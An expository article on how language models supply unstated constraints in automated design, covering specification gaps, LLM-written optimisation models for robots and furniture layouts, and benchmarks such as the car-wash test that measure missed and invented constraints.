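# Large language models as sources of common sense and as critics in automated design

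## What a design brief leaves unsaid, and how a language model can fill it in

In automated design, the designer specifies what can vary, what to improve and which limits to respect, and a program called an optimiser searches for a good design. It tries candidates, sometimes many thousands, until it finds nothing better. Engineers size aircraft wings and shape brackets this way, and similar programs arrange floor plans, furniture and screen layouts.

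A design brief is what the designer states beforehand, in words or numbers. It is never complete. Someone who asks for the lightest possible phone stand does not add that it must not fall over, since any colleague would know that. An optimiser, however, has only the brief. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to supply the unstated requirements using language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text.

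### The gap in symbols

Let x be the list of numbers that fix a design: lengths, thicknesses, angles. The brief then amounts to a problem of this form:

minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0

Here f is the objective, the quantity the designer wants to minimise, such as mass or cost, and g is the set of stated constraints, each satisfied when its value is zero or less. To maximise a quantity, the designer minimises its negative. g also includes the upper and lower bounds on each variable.

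The designer would not accept every x that passes. The designer also has implicit constraints, h(x) ≤ 0, which were never written down, and unwritten preferences among the designs that satisfy both g and h. Together, these constraints and preferences make up the specification gap. Adding h can only rule designs out, so the best f under g alone is always at least as good as the best f under g and h. The best design found without h therefore never scores worse on the stated objective, and usually scores better, so the score can't be used to detect that a design violates h.

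In an invented example, a phone stand has one variable, the depth b of its base, which may be anywhere from 20 to 100 mm. The stand weighs 2 g per millimetre of b, and the goal in the brief is to minimise mass. The optimiser returns b = 20 mm, which gives a mass of 40 g. That stand tips over when it holds a phone, because the phone's centre of gravity is 45 mm back from the front edge and the base is only 20 mm deep. (The example ignores the stand's own weight, which helps a little.) The designer had in mind b ≥ 55 mm, or h(b) = 55 − b ≤ 0, which allows 45 mm to reach under the phone's centre of gravity and a 10 mm margin for taps on the screen. With that constraint, the optimiser returns 55 mm and 110 g, which is 70 g heavier than the stand that tips.

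The 10 mm margin already reflects a preference between low mass and a large margin. Suppose the designer instead treats these as two separate objectives. Each extra millimetre of base depth adds 1 mm of margin and 2 g of mass, so no depth is best on both. The Pareto front is the set of designs that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another, and here it includes every depth from 20 to 100 mm. After computing the front, the designer still has to choose a point on it.

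Real problems have far more variables. Topology optimization decides where in a given volume to place material, usually to make the stiffest structure from a fixed amount of material, so x needs an entry for every small cell of the volume. *TO-Agents* (Stewart, Chen and Ahmed, 2026), whose system also designs a phone stand, lists what an engineer has to settle before such a run: objective, loads, supports, material behaviour, geometric and manufacturing limits, and the settings of the algorithm itself. It calls human preferences "incomplete, implicit, or contested". When they are contested, as when a client and an engineer disagree, there is no single h to recover.

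### Why an omission goes to the limit

The stand's base came out 20 mm deep, the shallowest the brief allowed, and there is a general reason for this result.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their paper is about AI systems with incomplete goals, but the argument also applies to design. A person cares about L attributes and wants more of each, but the objective includes only J of them, with J < L. The attributes share a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, and C rises with every one of them, so they can't all keep increasing. Each attribute also has a floor. The first theorem states that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some of the shared budget to increase an included attribute. That would raise the objective, so the state could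 not have been final. In the phone stand, the two attributes are lightness and stability, and the floor on stability is the 20 mm bound.

The theorem's assumptions show where to expect trouble. An omitted attribute that does not compete with the objective, such as the stand's colour, ends up arbitrary, and one that improves with the objective, such as the cost of material, comes out well without being specified. The theorem does not by itself establish harm, because the floor, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark, "may not even be suboptimal". Optimising can also help for a while. In their worked example, a content feed whose objective covers two of the four things its designers value, true value first rises, then levels off and falls. Similarly, if a stand starts at 100 mm and 200 g, the designer welcomes every gram saved down to 55 mm and none after that.

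How bad the end state gets depends on the lower bounds on the omitted attributes. Roughly, their second theorem is that if the feasible states above any given level of value form a bounded set, then a low enough lower bound on an omitted attribute guarantees that the optimisation ends below that level. Sensible bounds therefore limit the damage. Martins and Ning (2022) give the extreme case in the textbook *Engineering Design Optimization*. Without a lower bound on thickness, an optimiser minimising weight arrives at negative sizes, because these yield negative weight.

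Mentioning every attribute is not enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which builds on the same framework, finds conditions under which optimising an objective ends in catastrophe even though the objective covers everything people care about. A mild version of this happens with the phone stand. If the designer rewards stability by subtracting w grams for each millimetre of base, the task is to minimise 2b − wb. The answer is 20 mm for any w below 2 and 100 mm for any w above 2, and no value of w singles out 55 mm.

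Martins and Ning write that an optimiser "tends to exploit any weaknesses you might have in your formulation", and they advise designers to re-examine any bound at which a variable comes to rest. This is a good check, but good designs also sit at limits. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* (2024) gives the example of an aircraft wing, where the search removes material until the wing starts to break, and the best wing lies just short of that point. The 55 mm stand also rests exactly on its constraint, so any error in the constraint passes into the design in full. Whoever supplies h therefore has to get the number right as well as the kind of constraint. A requirement 5 mm too large makes the stand 10 g too heavy, and one 15 mm too small makes it tip.

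### Older ways of closing the gap

Before 2023, it was mostly people who filled in what a design brief left unsaid, most often by looking at the result and trying again. Martins and Ning think a first formulation is unlikely to yield a practical design. They describe engineers changing the objective, adding or dropping constraints, and rerunning. Each round takes expert time, and any fault that nobody notices stays in the design.

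Other methods build in the designer's wishes more directly, and Stewart and colleagues review those for topology optimization. In some, the designer writes rules that fix the number and position of holes or mark regions where material must stay. In others, the designer inspects a first result, picks out a region, and thickens or removes members there. In one system, designers score a set of alternatives and add sketches, and the software converts both into weights for the next run. This is one of a wider family of methods that fit a model to people's ratings or comparisons, a problem economists have long studied as preference elicitation. Earlier work cited in *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) inferred an optimisation model from sample solutions.

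All of these approaches need human input for each new case. Rules cover only what somebody thought to write down, steering tires the person doing it, and a model fitted to ratings of chairs is of little use for phone stands.

### What training on text might add

People leave the obvious out of a design brief but state it in some of their other writing. Buyers complain in reviews that a stand falls over, woodworking manuals give seat heights, and safety standards include requirements that no client would think to request. A model trained on enough of this material may connect "phone stand" with "tips backwards" even if the brief doesn't mention tipping. This is a commonsense prior, an expectation of what is normal or wanted that the model forms in training and uses before any evidence from the case at hand.

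*From Concept to Manufacturing* (Picard, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) adds a practical reason for using these models. Engineering datasets are mostly small, so a model that already has general knowledge is attractive. The paper studies vision-language models, which are language models that also take images. An encoder turns the picture into input that the language model processes along with the text. Images are useful in design because some faults, such as a base that is too short, are easier to see than to describe. In one test, GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, chose which of two milk-frother sketches was closer to a third. On 50 repeated questions it gave the same answer 94% of the time, while eleven people who had done the same task ranged from 41.6% to 91.6%. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but a map of the designs built from GPT-4V's choices strongly resembled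 the maps built from people's.

Better training will not enable a language model to fill in everything a brief leaves unsaid. Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026), in *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, point out that high-level requirements do not determine the engineering model, and that some of the missing information, such as friction in a particular drivetrain, has to come from measurement or the manufacturer. A language model can supply the rule that a base must reach under the phone's centre of gravity, but the figure of 45 mm depends on this phone at this angle.

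Researchers have put language models to four uses in design, and each has a place in the phone-stand example.

| Use | In the phone-stand example | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|
| Writing constraints | The model receives the brief and adds b ≥ 55 mm | b ≥ 40 gives a stand that tips; b ≥ 80 gives one that is 50 g too heavy |
| Translating words | The designer writes "light, but steady on a desk", and the model turns this into "minimise 2b with at least 10 mm of margin" | The solver finds the exact answer to a problem nobody posed |
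| Supplying starting beliefs | The model guesses that good bases measure 50 to 80 mm, and a search that builds and tests stands begins there | Early tests go to waste, but later measurements can correct the guess |
| Scoring candidates | The model, now a critic, compares pictures of several stands and marks down the 20 mm one | A bad stand passes, or a good one fails |

### The first broad trial

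Makatura, Foshey and colleagues (2023), in *How Can Large Language Models Help Humans in Design And Manufacturing?*, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at every stage from a text description to a finished object. They worked in the chat interface between May and July 2023 and built a cabinet and a quadcopter (a small four-rotor drone). The study is a long series of worked conversations that documents kinds of success and failure but gives little evidence of how often each occurs.

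GPT-4 filled some gaps in the briefs but missed others. Given only the overall size of a table, it supplied sensible leg lengths and a thickness for the top, but the top floated clear of the legs. When asked whether a wooden chair would hold a load, it assumed oak, produced strength figures and checked the legs for crushing, but it left out buckling unless the researchers raised it. It did worst on centre of gravity, the deciding quantity in the phone stand example. Many attempts to find a chair's centre of gravity produced nothing usable, and the closest simply placed it in the middle of the seat. When GPT-4 wrote functions for the quadcopter's performance, it omitted the requirement that the controller's voltage stay constant, which the researchers thought obvious to anyone in the field. Once they stated the requirement, it explained correctly why it mattered, so it had the relevant knowledge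 but hadn't used it without a prompt.

The trial also includes a real case like the tipping stand. Asked for the most stable table, GPT-4 wrote code to lower the centre of mass. Nobody had mentioned a usable height, so the optimiser shrank the legs and top to the smallest sizes the bounds allowed. In another conversation, GPT-4 suggested eight measures of a good chair, and the user chose tipping angle and volume of material. GPT-4 then proposed a standard evolutionary algorithm to trace the Pareto front between them. Its code omitted the bounds it had suggested earlier for the chair's dimensions, and when reminded, it supplied different ones.

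The failures that later researchers took up came from part sourcing, where GPT-4 had to name real products. It listed the kinds of part a quadcopter needs completely and correctly. Among the ten specific parts it chose, Makatura and colleagues counted four major errors: two products that the named manufacturer did not make, one circuit board that another item on the list already included, and one transmitter listed as a transmitter and receiver. It also misstated load ratings for shelf brackets, giving 1,000 lb instead of 300 lb in one case and 500 lb instead of 1,300 lb in another. Of five part numbers from the hardware supplier McMaster-Carr, four were wrong. GPT-4 gave sound advice on checking that parts fit together, but then produced lists that failed the check. After Makatura and colleagues corrected the four quadcopter errors and bought the parts, the quadcopter took off, hovered and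 landed.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and a fixed catalogue prevents a model from inventing products, but choosing parts that work together has proved harder. Wilhelm and colleagues ran a related test in which GPT-5.5 designed a quadcopter and a small wheeled robot from real catalogues. They could not verify any of its 30 designs as feasible. Twenty-three broke at least one constraint, and the other seven could not be decided because product data was missing. GPT-5.5 was given the high-level requirements but had to work out for itself the detailed constraints used to judge its designs.

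## Asking the model to write the missing constraints

Wilhelm and colleagues used 30 robots that GPT-5.5 put together from catalogues as the baseline. In the method they propose, the language model instead writes formulas for the conditions that any workable set of parts has to meet, and a conventional solver chooses the parts.

Writing such formulas has mostly been work for specialists. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, cite a survey in which 81% of users of Gurobi, a commercial solver, held advanced degrees. They say the work is difficult partly because a problem description can contain many implicit constraints, which an expert has to infer.

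### From brief to solver

Wilhelm and colleagues give the language model the brief and a list of what can vary. For each type of component, they also give it the properties that the catalogue records, their units, and how often entries include them. One finished model shows the format. The list of properties matters because a solver can only check a rule against data. For example, a rule that motors must stay cool has no effect if no catalogue lists motor temperatures.

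The language model uses this material to draft the objectives, the constraints and any intermediate quantities, such as total mass. A designer reads the draft and edits the formulas or asks the language model to change them, explain them or suggest what is missing. The designer might add an omitted constraint that shaft diameters must match, ask for a motor model that includes friction, or enter a value measured on a real robot. The solver then searches the catalogues and returns a Pareto front.

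For the phone stand, the language model might draft the rule b ≥ c + m. The designer would then measure c, the distance back to the phone's centre of gravity, and choose the margin m.

Wilhelm and colleagues tried the method on two robots, a quadcopter and a wheeled robot that follows a line on the floor. The quadcopter has eight types of component, with 33 to 96 candidates for each. The line follower has seven types, with 17 to 491 candidates for each, which makes more than 20 trillion combinations. The finished quadcopter model contains 34 constraints and the line follower's contains 61. Both models have the same three objectives: low cost, high speed and a large payload.

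### Three rules for a quadcopter

The paper's appendix prints part of the quadcopter model. One rule keeps the propellers from hitting each other:

propeller diameter ≤ 0.90 × wheelbase / √2

The wheelbase of a quadcopter is the diagonal distance between opposite motors. On a square frame, neighbouring motors are wheelbase/√2 apart, and their propellers touch when the diameter equals that distance. The factor 0.90 keeps a tenth of the spacing free, a requirement no client would think to put in a brief. On a frame with a 250 mm wheelbase, the largest allowed diameter is 159 mm, so a 6-inch propeller (152 mm) fits and a 7-inch one (178 mm) does not.

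Another rule requires ten minutes in the air:

α × C × V / (P_h + P_a) ≥ 600 s

C is the battery's capacity and V its voltage, so C × V is the energy it stores. The constant α is the share of that energy assumed to be usable in the model, and its value of 0.80 is debatable. P_h is the power needed to hover, and P_a is a fixed 5 W for everything else on board. A 1.5 Ah battery at 11.1 V stores about 60 kJ, so with α at 0.80 it can deliver 80 W for ten minutes. Raising α to 1 would increase this power limit by a quarter, to 100 W.

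Hover power has its own formula:

P_h = W^(3/2) / (η √(2ρA))

W is the weight of the aircraft with a 300 g load, η is an efficiency of 0.55, ρ is the density of air and A is the total area that the propellers sweep. Because of the exponent, an aircraft that is 20% heavier needs 31% more power to hover. A bigger battery adds weight, so flying time increases by a smaller proportion than battery capacity. Bigger propellers reduce the power needed, but the aircraft then needs a wider frame to satisfy the rule about propeller diameter. Almost every choice of part affects several constraints.

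The last of the three concerns the electronic speed controller, which feeds current to a motor. The controller's continuous current rating multiplied by the battery voltage must be at least the motor's continuous power. The rule is simple, but many catalogue entries for motors don't give the continuous power.

### Letting the model choose the parts

For the baseline, GPT-5.5 worked without the written constraints or the solver. Wilhelm and colleagues asked it for one complete design at a time, five times for each objective, always in a fresh conversation. Nine of the fifteen quadcopters broke a constraint, and the other six lacked the data needed to judge them. Fourteen of the fifteen line followers broke a constraint, and the other one lacked data.

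The failed quadcopters failed mainly on the power ratings of their motors and speed controllers. The line followers failed for a wider range of reasons, including electrical limits, running time and payload. Most of the quadcopters with undecided results had a motor with no listed continuous power. GPT-5.5 could have used peak power instead, but a motor can't sustain its peak power.

A design has to satisfy all its constraints at once, which is hard. If a line follower had an independent 95% chance of meeting each of its 61 constraints, it would meet them all about 4% of the time. Real constraints are not independent, but the figure illustrates how a sensible-looking list of parts can fail.

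The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.5. The finished models used to judge its designs included human revisions that it never saw, and it had to search without a solver. We therefore can't tell from this result whether it failed because it overlooked constraints or because it searched badly.

An older experiment separates the two causes. *Planning Anything with Rigor* (Hao, Zhang and Fan, 2024) tested language models on planning problems, one of which was to supply three cafés with coffee from three suppliers through two roasteries at the lowest cost. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, found the best plan for 25.9% of the questions when it read the problem in ordinary language. It found the best plan for 34.2% when given a mathematical formulation that stated every constraint, so most of the failures came from the search. GPT-4o, which did far worse than o1-preview when it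 planned directly, reached 64.7% by writing the formulation itself and passing it to a solver.

These models are old, and current ones search much better. A solver is still useful because it can prove that no better design exists under the stated rules. Even a good design picked by a language model comes without that proof.

### Two reasonable models of the same robot

That proof covers only what the optimization model contains. Suppose the language model and the designer together write constraints ĥ(x) ≤ 0 as their best attempt at the designer's true requirements h(x) ≤ 0. The solver then finds the best design that satisfies g and ĥ. Where ĥ is looser than h, the optimum tends to lie in the region that h would have ruled out, for the same reason that the phone stand came out 20 mm deep. Wilhelm and colleagues say that they guarantee feasibility and optimality with respect to the finished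 model and the given catalogues, and not necessarily for the physical robot.

To see how much this matters, they compared their line-follower model with one an expert had written independently for the same catalogues and requirements. They solved both models and tested the best designs from each against the other.

| Best designs from | Tested against | Feasible | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's model | The assisted model | 29 of 69 | 6 |
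| The assisted model | The expert's model | 7 of 34 | 0 |

The battery was the largest source of disagreement. The assisted model allows for efficiency losses and counts only part of the listed energy as usable, whereas the expert's model counts all of it. The assisted model can therefore reject robots that the expert's model accepts, but this stricter rule can't by itself explain why 27 of the assisted designs failed the expert's model. The two models also calculate power differently and represent the power supply differently, which changes which motors count as compatible with it.

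Wilhelm and colleagues rightly treat neither model as the truth, since only building and running the robots could show which battery assumption is better. The comparison does show that a model can look reasonable and pass a designer's review, yet give different results from another competent model for most of the designs it recommends. Unlike a bare list of parts, a model lets designers trace the difference to a formula and check it by measurement.

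Revising the model also had a large effect. The fifth version of the assisted model was the first with all three objectives, and it produced 43 best designs. Later versions added drag at the robot's rear contact point, more cautious constants, and corrections from earlier observations of physical robots. Under the finished model, 19 of the 43 designs broke a constraint. The other 24 were still feasible, but for each one the finished model produced a design at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one. By the ninth version, 22 of 32 designs passed.

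Under the same finished model, 24 of the 43 designs from the fifth version were feasible, compared with none of the fifteen baseline line followers that GPT-5.5 chose directly. Written constraints and a solver therefore helped considerably, even before the later corrections. The comparison is rough and biased towards the fifth version, since the finished model was developed from it.

### Getting unstated constraints onto the page

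Designers can correct a bad constraint more easily than they can notice a missing one, so several systems try to make the language model's first draft more complete.

In 2024, Hao and colleagues treated implicit constraints separately. In the coffee problem, the unstated rules are that a roastery can't roast more beans than it receives, that it can't ship more coffee than it roasts, and that every quantity must be a non-negative whole number. Before any code is written, their system prompts the language model to list the decision variables and check each pair for a relation, stated or not. The model must give its reasoning before its answer. The pair "beans received" and "coffee roasted" directly suggests the first unstated rule.

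Without this defining step, the share of coffee questions that GPT-4o answered optimally fell from 64.7% to 8.6%. Across five problems of this type, the average fell from 79.1% to 63.7%. The step also covers the goal and the stated constraints, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the implicit constraints alone. On a warehouse routing problem, GPT-4o did better without the step, scoring 90% compared with 72%.

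The remaining failures show how a missing constraint can let a solver return an impossible plan. When GPT-4o left out the constraint linking shipments to roasting, or roasting to bean deliveries, the cheapest plan was to buy or roast nothing and still send coffee to the cafés. Leaving out the rule against negative quantities can lead to negative shipments.

*Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the name of the problem's class as another way to help the model recall missing constraints. In one example, canals of known capacity connect nine reservoirs, and the task is to send as much water as possible from the first reservoir to the last. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, wrote down the capacities and the objective but omitted the rule that whatever flows into an intermediate reservoir must also flow out. Without this rule, the solver fills every canal, and the total it reports may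 include water that never reaches the last reservoir. GPT-4o-mini could still identify the task as a maximum flow problem, a standard textbook class. When Liu and colleagues asked it to formulate the class first, it included the missing rule. GPT-4 had shown the same pattern with the quadcopter's controller voltage.

*Opt-Verifier* first prompts a language model to list the problem's class, its variant, and its individual constraints, including implicit ones. The model writes its formulation from the problem description and this list. Another prompt has it translate the formulation back into a list of the same kind, and the system compares the two lists. Once the solver has run, the model also describes the numerical answer in words and judges whether it makes sense, which should catch errors such as a reservoir releasing more water than it receives.

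Another example is a salesperson who has to visit five cities once each and return home. *Opt-Verifier* lists a rule against subtours, which are separate loops that together pass through every city once. The description never mentions this rule, but without it, the cheapest answer at the example's travel costs is a pair of disconnected loops costing 140. The cheapest real tour costs 159.

The name of the class matters less than the list of constraints it helps to produce. On IndustryOR, a benchmark of 100 problems from industry, the full system solved 45 problems, compared with 41 without the name of the class and 30 without the individual constraints. These scores should be read with some caution, because Xiao and colleagues found high error rates in the common benchmarks, including at least 26.4% in NL4Opt. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated their tests on cleaned versions. The system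 solved 86.0% of NL4Opt and 52.3% of IndustryOR, compared with 61.2% and 38.1% for plain prompting.

In formulations with errors that language models had actually made, both checks caught a smaller share of the mistakes in constraints than in objectives. Comparing the lists caught 67% of the mistakes in constraints and 89% of those in objectives, while checking the solution caught 79% and 94%. The comparison also misses any rule that the language model leaves out of both the first list and the formulation, because the two then agree.

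It is uncertain how far the trick applies to product design. A phone stand doesn't belong to a textbook class the way a network of canals does. Liu and colleagues argue that a merely similar class can still serve as a reference, and some parts of a design have standard treatments, such as the formula for hover power. But the rule about propeller clearance comes from picturing the object.

### Rules for a furnished room

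Furnishing a room takes even more rules of this kind. A brief for a bookshop with several study stations may omit that chairs should face desks and shelves should stand against walls. Language models can supply these relations in words, which a program then has to turn into positions.

*Holodeck* (2023) was an early system of this type. A language model proposed relations between pieces of furniture, and a search placed the pieces one at a time on a grid. The search could break some of the proposed relations if necessary, but never allowed collisions or furniture outside the room. An alternative solver enforced all the relations except "near" and "far", which it treated as goals. *HOLODECK 2.0* (2025) added a repair step for when the solver can't place an object. The solver reports which object's constraints caused the failure, and the language model rewrites the constraints.

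Recent systems have dropped the grid. Gu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *R3L*, have GPT-5 propose relations along with distances, and they convert each relation into a penalty that is zero when the relation holds and grows as the layout departs from it. For a chair that should face a desk, the penalty is

1 − (v · d) / ‖d‖

where v is an arrow of length 1 in the direction the chair faces and d is the arrow from the chair to the desk. A chair that faces the desk scores 0, one turned sideways scores 1, and one with its back to the desk scores 2. For a target distance, the penalty is the squared difference between the actual distance and the target. The optimiser adds up all these penalties, along with others for collisions and for corners that stick out through the walls, and shifts and turns the furniture to reduce the total.

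This works only if GPT-5's relations are consistent, which is harder to achieve when they form long chains. Suppose a lamp stands to the left of an armchair, the armchair faces a sofa, and the sofa stands against the east wall. To place the lamp in the room, the language model has to translate "left" from the armchair's frame of reference to the sofa's and then to the room's, and small errors add up. In *R3L*, GPT-5 first groups objects that belong together, such as a table and its chairs, arranges each group independently of the room, and then places it as a single block. Before the optimiser starts, GPT-5 also has to write out the estimated position and outline of every object, look for overlaps and revise the relations.

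The optimiser treats GPT-5's distances as estimates. The first pass satisfies the relations and ignores collisions. The second pass accounts for collisions and may also change the distances, with a penalty that grows as they move away from GPT-5's values. Matching objects, such as two chairs at one table, share one distance, so the arrangement stays symmetrical when the optimiser moves them apart.

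Gu and colleagues tested the system on 27 rooms of nine types, with up to 40 pieces of furniture in a room. They compared it with *Holodeck* and two other systems, all running on GPT-5. One of these, LayoutGPT, has the language model write the coordinates directly.

| System | Objects in collision | Objects partly outside the room | How well the room follows the brief, rated by people (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
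| LayoutGPT | 4.3% | 8.1% | 5.7 |
| *Holodeck* | 1.3% | 0.8% | 4.3 |
| *R3L* | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.9 |

Layouts from direct coordinates followed the brief better than *Holodeck*'s but put some of the furniture through the walls, while *Holodeck*'s kept it inside. To find out how much of *R3L*'s advantage came from better relations, Gu and colleagues switched off the penalties for collisions and walls. With these off, 1.6% of the objects ended up partly outside the room, compared with 7.9% without the grouping and self-checking.

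*R3L* still produces some rooms that have no collisions but leave too little space for a person to walk between the furniture. One of its penalties covers the gap between two objects, so GPT-5 can specify space between a particular pair. But none of the penalties requires a clear path through the room.

In most of these systems, a designer who spots such a fault can add a rule only by choosing from a fixed set of relations or by writing code. *Co-DSL* (Jones, Wu and Agrawala, 2026) lets users build the set themselves. The user describes a pattern in words, such as chairs spaced evenly around a table. The language model writes two pieces of code, one that arranges objects in the pattern and one that checks whether a layout fits it. It also sets up small test scenes with varying starting positions. The user says what is wrong with the results, or marks layouts that the check has misjudged,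 and the model revises the code. For each new room, the model combines patterns from the user's library, and a solver looks for a layout that satisfies them all. If the solver finds none, it reports which patterns failed.

Across five kinds of layout, people preferred the results more often than those of earlier systems with fixed sets of relations. An expert built the libraries for that comparison, but in a separate study non-experts also created patterns that behaved as they intended, without writing code. The method suits requirements that a model could not learn from any amount of text, such as how a particular person likes to arrange the monitors on a desk. It still depends on the user noticing that a pattern is missing.

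## Constraints the model misses and constraints it invents

When a language model fills in a design brief, it can fail to apply an implicit constraint that holds (under-activation) or apply one that does not (over-activation).

In February 2026, under-activation became widely known through a question on social media. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

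Within days, the software company Opper ran a larger trial, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Eleven models answered correctly at the first attempt, but only five did so ten times out of ten. GPT-5 was right seven times. Newer models still disagree. On a later Opper page that shows one answer from each model, Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving because the car has to be at the car wash, while GPT-5.5 chose walking because driving so short a distance wastes fuel. Single answers are weak evidence, though, because GPT-5 varied so much between runs.

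*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the mistake to salience. The question includes the distance of 50 metres but not the need for the car, so the models work out the best way to cover a short distance. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) presents evidence that the answer is often fixed before the reasoning starts. The reasoning sometimes mentioned the car's location, but the answer didn't take it into account. The error is hard to catch because a reader sees a careful comparison of time, fuel and convenience.

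A design brief has the same structure. "As light as possible" is on the page, and "must not fall over" is not.

### Why correct answers can mislead

One model on Opper's later page chose driving because it "eliminates the need to walk with a potentially wet car". The answer is right, but the reason has nothing to do with getting the car to the car wash. A test that scores only the answer would count this response as fully correct.

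Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, deal with this by asking each question in two versions. In the Active version, the hidden constraint holds: the car needs washing. In the Removed version, a change to one fact lifts the constraint. The person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, and can sensibly walk. Driving is the cautious option in both. The test then needs two numbers:

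- p_A is how often the model chooses the cautious option in the Active version, where it is right.
- p_R is how often the model chooses the cautious option in the Removed version, where it is wrong.

The under-activation rate is 1 − p_A, and the over-activation rate is p_R. Selectivity is the difference between the two numbers:

S = p_A − p_R

A model that applies the constraint exactly when it holds has S = 1. A model that recommends driving for every errand has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so S = 0. Both models would get a perfect score if accuracy were measured only on the Active questions.

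The size of this distortion follows from the definitions. Let B be the average accuracy over the two versions, (p_A + 1 − p_R)/2. Then

p_A − B = ½ [p_R − (1 − p_A)]

The bracket is over-activation minus under-activation. Testing only the Active version therefore flatters any model that invents constraints more often than it misses them.

### A requirement that acts like a preference

Li and colleagues first examined the car-wash question itself in seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. They did not let the models write out any reasoning. They read off the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the immediate answer and computed

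s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

for distances d from 10 m to 100 km. A positive s favours walking. For comparison, they did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close.

In all seven models, the car-wash curve fell with distance much as the coffee curve did, but from a lower starting point. The shortest tested distance at which Qwen3-32B favored driving was 5 km for coffee and 2 km for the car wash. The car-wash errand strengthened the preference for driving, but a short enough distance still outweighed it. If the need for the car had been decisive, s would have been negative at every distance.

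GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to favour driving at every distance, but its curve had the same shape as the others. It barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 m away, so the errand had to shift its preference only slightly for it to favour driving. On the original question alone, it would have looked like the only model that had understood the problem.

The requirement acted as a penalty, which a large enough gain elsewhere can offset, when it should have been a hard constraint. This is an argument for having the language model write its rules down for a solver, as in the systems of the previous section. The language model must still identify the rule, but once b ≥ 55 mm is in the problem, no saving in mass can override it.

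### One hundred pairs

Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to find out how widespread the failure is, and tested 14 models on its 500 prompts. HOB sorts hidden constraints into five families. In the presence family, which includes the car-wash problem, an object has to be at the destination. In the other four, the means can't do the job, a precondition fails, the service isn't on offer, or a step or opening time gets in the way. The models averaged 61.5% on presence questions and between 81.7% and 93.3% on the other families. They also did worse when the distracting cue was stronger. On 19 scenarios written with cues of several strengths, accuracy was 70.0% with the strongest cue and 84.3% with the weakest.

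HOB covers many situations, but its paired versions differ by about ten words on average, so the wording alone could change a model's answer. CORE-100 is a stricter set of 100 pairs, chosen from 141 candidates, whose versions differ very little. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object too heavy for a person to carry with one that isn't. Five people rated each version, and a scenario qualified only if at least four of them agreed on the better option. Two other people checked that nothing else had changed.

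Li and colleagues gave each version to ten models seven times in July 2026, as a choice between two options. The last column of the table gives p_A for only the 16 presence scenarios.

| | p_A | p_R | S | p_A, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
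| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – |

All ten models invented constraints more often than they missed them. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, so it ranks first on p_A, but it ranks fourth on selectivity because it also chose the cautious option in 18% of the Removed questions. GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option in 31% of them, about three times the human rate. Its accuracy on the Active questions is 0.11 higher than its average accuracy, the largest gap among the ten models.

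Only DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the human raters. The human figures are somewhat flattering, because the same ratings decided which scenarios entered the set.

Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem. That is true on average, but four of the ten models scored 0.96 or more on presence questions. The original question is famous, so newer models may have been trained on it, which may have raised their scores. The remaining errors of these four models are almost all over-activation, which occurs on 12% to 19% of the Removed questions. All ten models are now behind the strongest public ones, which may do better on both presence and Removed questions.

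### Asking for a list of conditions

The previous section described systems that prompt a language model to list constraints before it writes a formulation. Li and colleagues used CORE-100 to test how three prompts of this kind affected the selectivity of four of the models. The first asked the model to think step by step, the second to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and the third to break the goal into steps or resources. After correction for multiple testing, only one of the twelve preregistered comparisons showed an improvement: breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04.

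Listing the conditions left GPT-5.4's p_A almost unchanged but raised its p_R by 0.05. Li and colleagues also used a prompt, separate from the twelve, that told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. This prompt raised DeepSeek R1's p_R by 0.31, barely changed its p_A, and cut its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. The model then tended to answer as if the constraint always held.

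Listing conditions raised overall scores on HOB. The share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right ten times out of ten rose from 65.8% to 74.8%, and Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. But Llama 4 Scout's score fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on the questions where a constraint held.

These results are consistent with the gains that Hao and colleagues measured on the coffee problem. GPT-4o often omitted the unstated rules there, so a list of them could help it a lot, whereas most of the models on CORE-100 were already close to the maximum on Active questions. Hao and colleagues also checked whether the final plan was optimal, so an invented constraint that changed the cost of the plan would have counted as an error. Their test is therefore better than Active accuracy alone, although a single score can't show whether a model missed a constraint or invented one.

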